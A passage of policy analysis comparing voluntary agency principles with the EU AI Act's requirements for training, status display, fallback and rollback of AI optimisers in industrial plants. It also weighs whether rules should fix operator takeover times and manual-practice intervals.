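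Under the weaker wording, a short general course on AI might be enough for a plant to comply, even if it never mentions the optimiser's limits or how to switch it off. The words about context give an inspector some basis for asking for more. Even Article 4 may not apply to every optimiser, because the Act covers only software that infers from its inputs how to generate its outputs. A PID controller falls outside that definition, and a conventional MPC with a fixed linear model might too.

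The law firm briefing *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (McCann FitzGerald, 2026) explains that a high-risk infrastructure system already in use before 2 December 2027 is exempt from the rules unless its design changes significantly. Systems used by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The amending regulation extends this exemption to later units of the same type and model, but does not specify whether retraining counts as a change of design. If it doesn't, a company could install a safety-related AI system in November 2027 and keep retraining it without ever having to meet Article 14.

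The Commission's guidelines on classification are still a draft, open for comment until July 2026, so their examples may change. Harmonised standards, the technical documents that set out one accepted way of complying, are late. The timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, records only one published standard for high-risk AI, on quality management. The nine agencies similarly complain that international AI standards broadly suit office IT better than plants.

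### Training, status and reversion compared

| | Joint principles | AI Act, high-risk systems | AI Act, other systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Voluntary | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 | Binding now |
| Training | AI basics, checks against other sensors, what to do about invalid outputs | Necessary competence, training and authority | Support for AI literacy, with no set level |
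| Showing what the AI is doing | Monitoring, ideally on existing operator screens; a separate identity in logs | An interface that allows effective oversight; automatic logs | Nothing specific |
| Reverting | Thresholds, and a return to conventional automation or manual control | Override, and a stop that leaves the system in a safe state | Nothing specific |

The principles are more useful than the Act to an engineer writing a training course or designing a fallback, because they list what to check and the kinds of control to return to. The Act also requires that overseers have authority, a requirement that can be enforced with fines. A plant with an energy-saving optimiser could sensibly use the principles for the technical work and Article 26's wording for its job descriptions, though neither binds it.

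The guidance and the law are both weakest on status indication. Neither expressly requires a screen to show whether the AI or a person chose the current setpoint, or to confirm that the fallback has taken over. Article 14 requires effective oversight, which might imply these things, but a provider could also conclude that a button and a green light are enough. The agencies' advice about operator screens comes from an example of maintenance software that can only read plant data, so it offers little guidance on AI that moves valves. Industry standards on displays and alarms fill some of the gap.

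Rollback gets little attention too. The agencies advise companies to maintain a "known good state" so they know when to restore a system from backup. Neither the agencies nor the Act requires a plant to check that an older model still matches its current sensors and equipment, although Japan's plant-safety guidelines suggest something similar.

### Whether rules should fix takeover times and practice intervals

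Neither document specifies how quickly an operator must be able to take over, how often operators must practise manual control, how many people a shift needs without the AI, or how long they must be able to keep the plant running that way. The Act does set a number where one figure can suit everybody, such as six months for keeping logs.

One argument for setting numbers is that inspectors can check them. "Necessary training" could mean a monthly simulator session or a slide show in the first week, and managers under pressure to cut costs have a reason to choose the slide show. Kluge's start-up experiments suggest that a written test might not reveal the difference. Safety regulators have also set numbers before, as the NRC did for emergency injection after Three Mile Island. The US workplace-safety rule for highly hazardous chemicals requires refresher training at least every three years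 and requires employers to consult their operators about how often to hold it.

The objection is that plants differ too much. The nine agencies note that timing requirements vary significantly by sector, and a simple sum shows by how much:

time available for takeover = time until the plant reaches a limit − time to notice the fault − time for the correction to work

Suppose the heated tank is at 80 °C when the optimiser fails and leaves the steam valve too far open, so that the steam adds 9 °C an hour instead of the 6 °C needed to hold the temperature. The tank reaches its 85 °C limit after about 109 minutes. If the operator needs 15 minutes to notice and the correction takes 10 minutes to work, 84 minutes remain. If a compressor reaches its limit 20 seconds after a fault, but noticing takes 15 seconds and the correction takes 10, the response is 5 seconds too slow. No operator can prevent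 this, so the plant needs automatic protection. A legal maximum response time of 30 minutes would not protect the compressor, though the tank's operator could easily meet it.

For practice intervals, the problem is a lack of evidence. The experiments on skill loss mostly tested students, and none shows how often experienced operators of an AI-controlled column need to practise. A number written into law now would be a guess, and the history of the AI Act suggests that correcting it could take years. Plants might also train only to meet the number, for example by always timing the takeover on a calm day with the best crew on shift.

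A rule could instead require each plant to work out its own takeover time with a calculation like the one above, test an ordinary crew against it without a warm-up, and shorten the practice interval if the crew fails. The regulator would check the calculation and the test results. Japan's guidelines already leave plants to set some target levels for their own AI. But a plant could choose generous assumptions, such as an operator who notices every fault within a minute, and an inspector would need to know the process well to object. A fixed maximum interval, like the three years in the American rule, would at least guarantee that every crew gets some practice. Three years looks far too long for a skill that students partly lost in two weeks, so it would be better for a regulator to fund experiments with real operators before setting a maximum.
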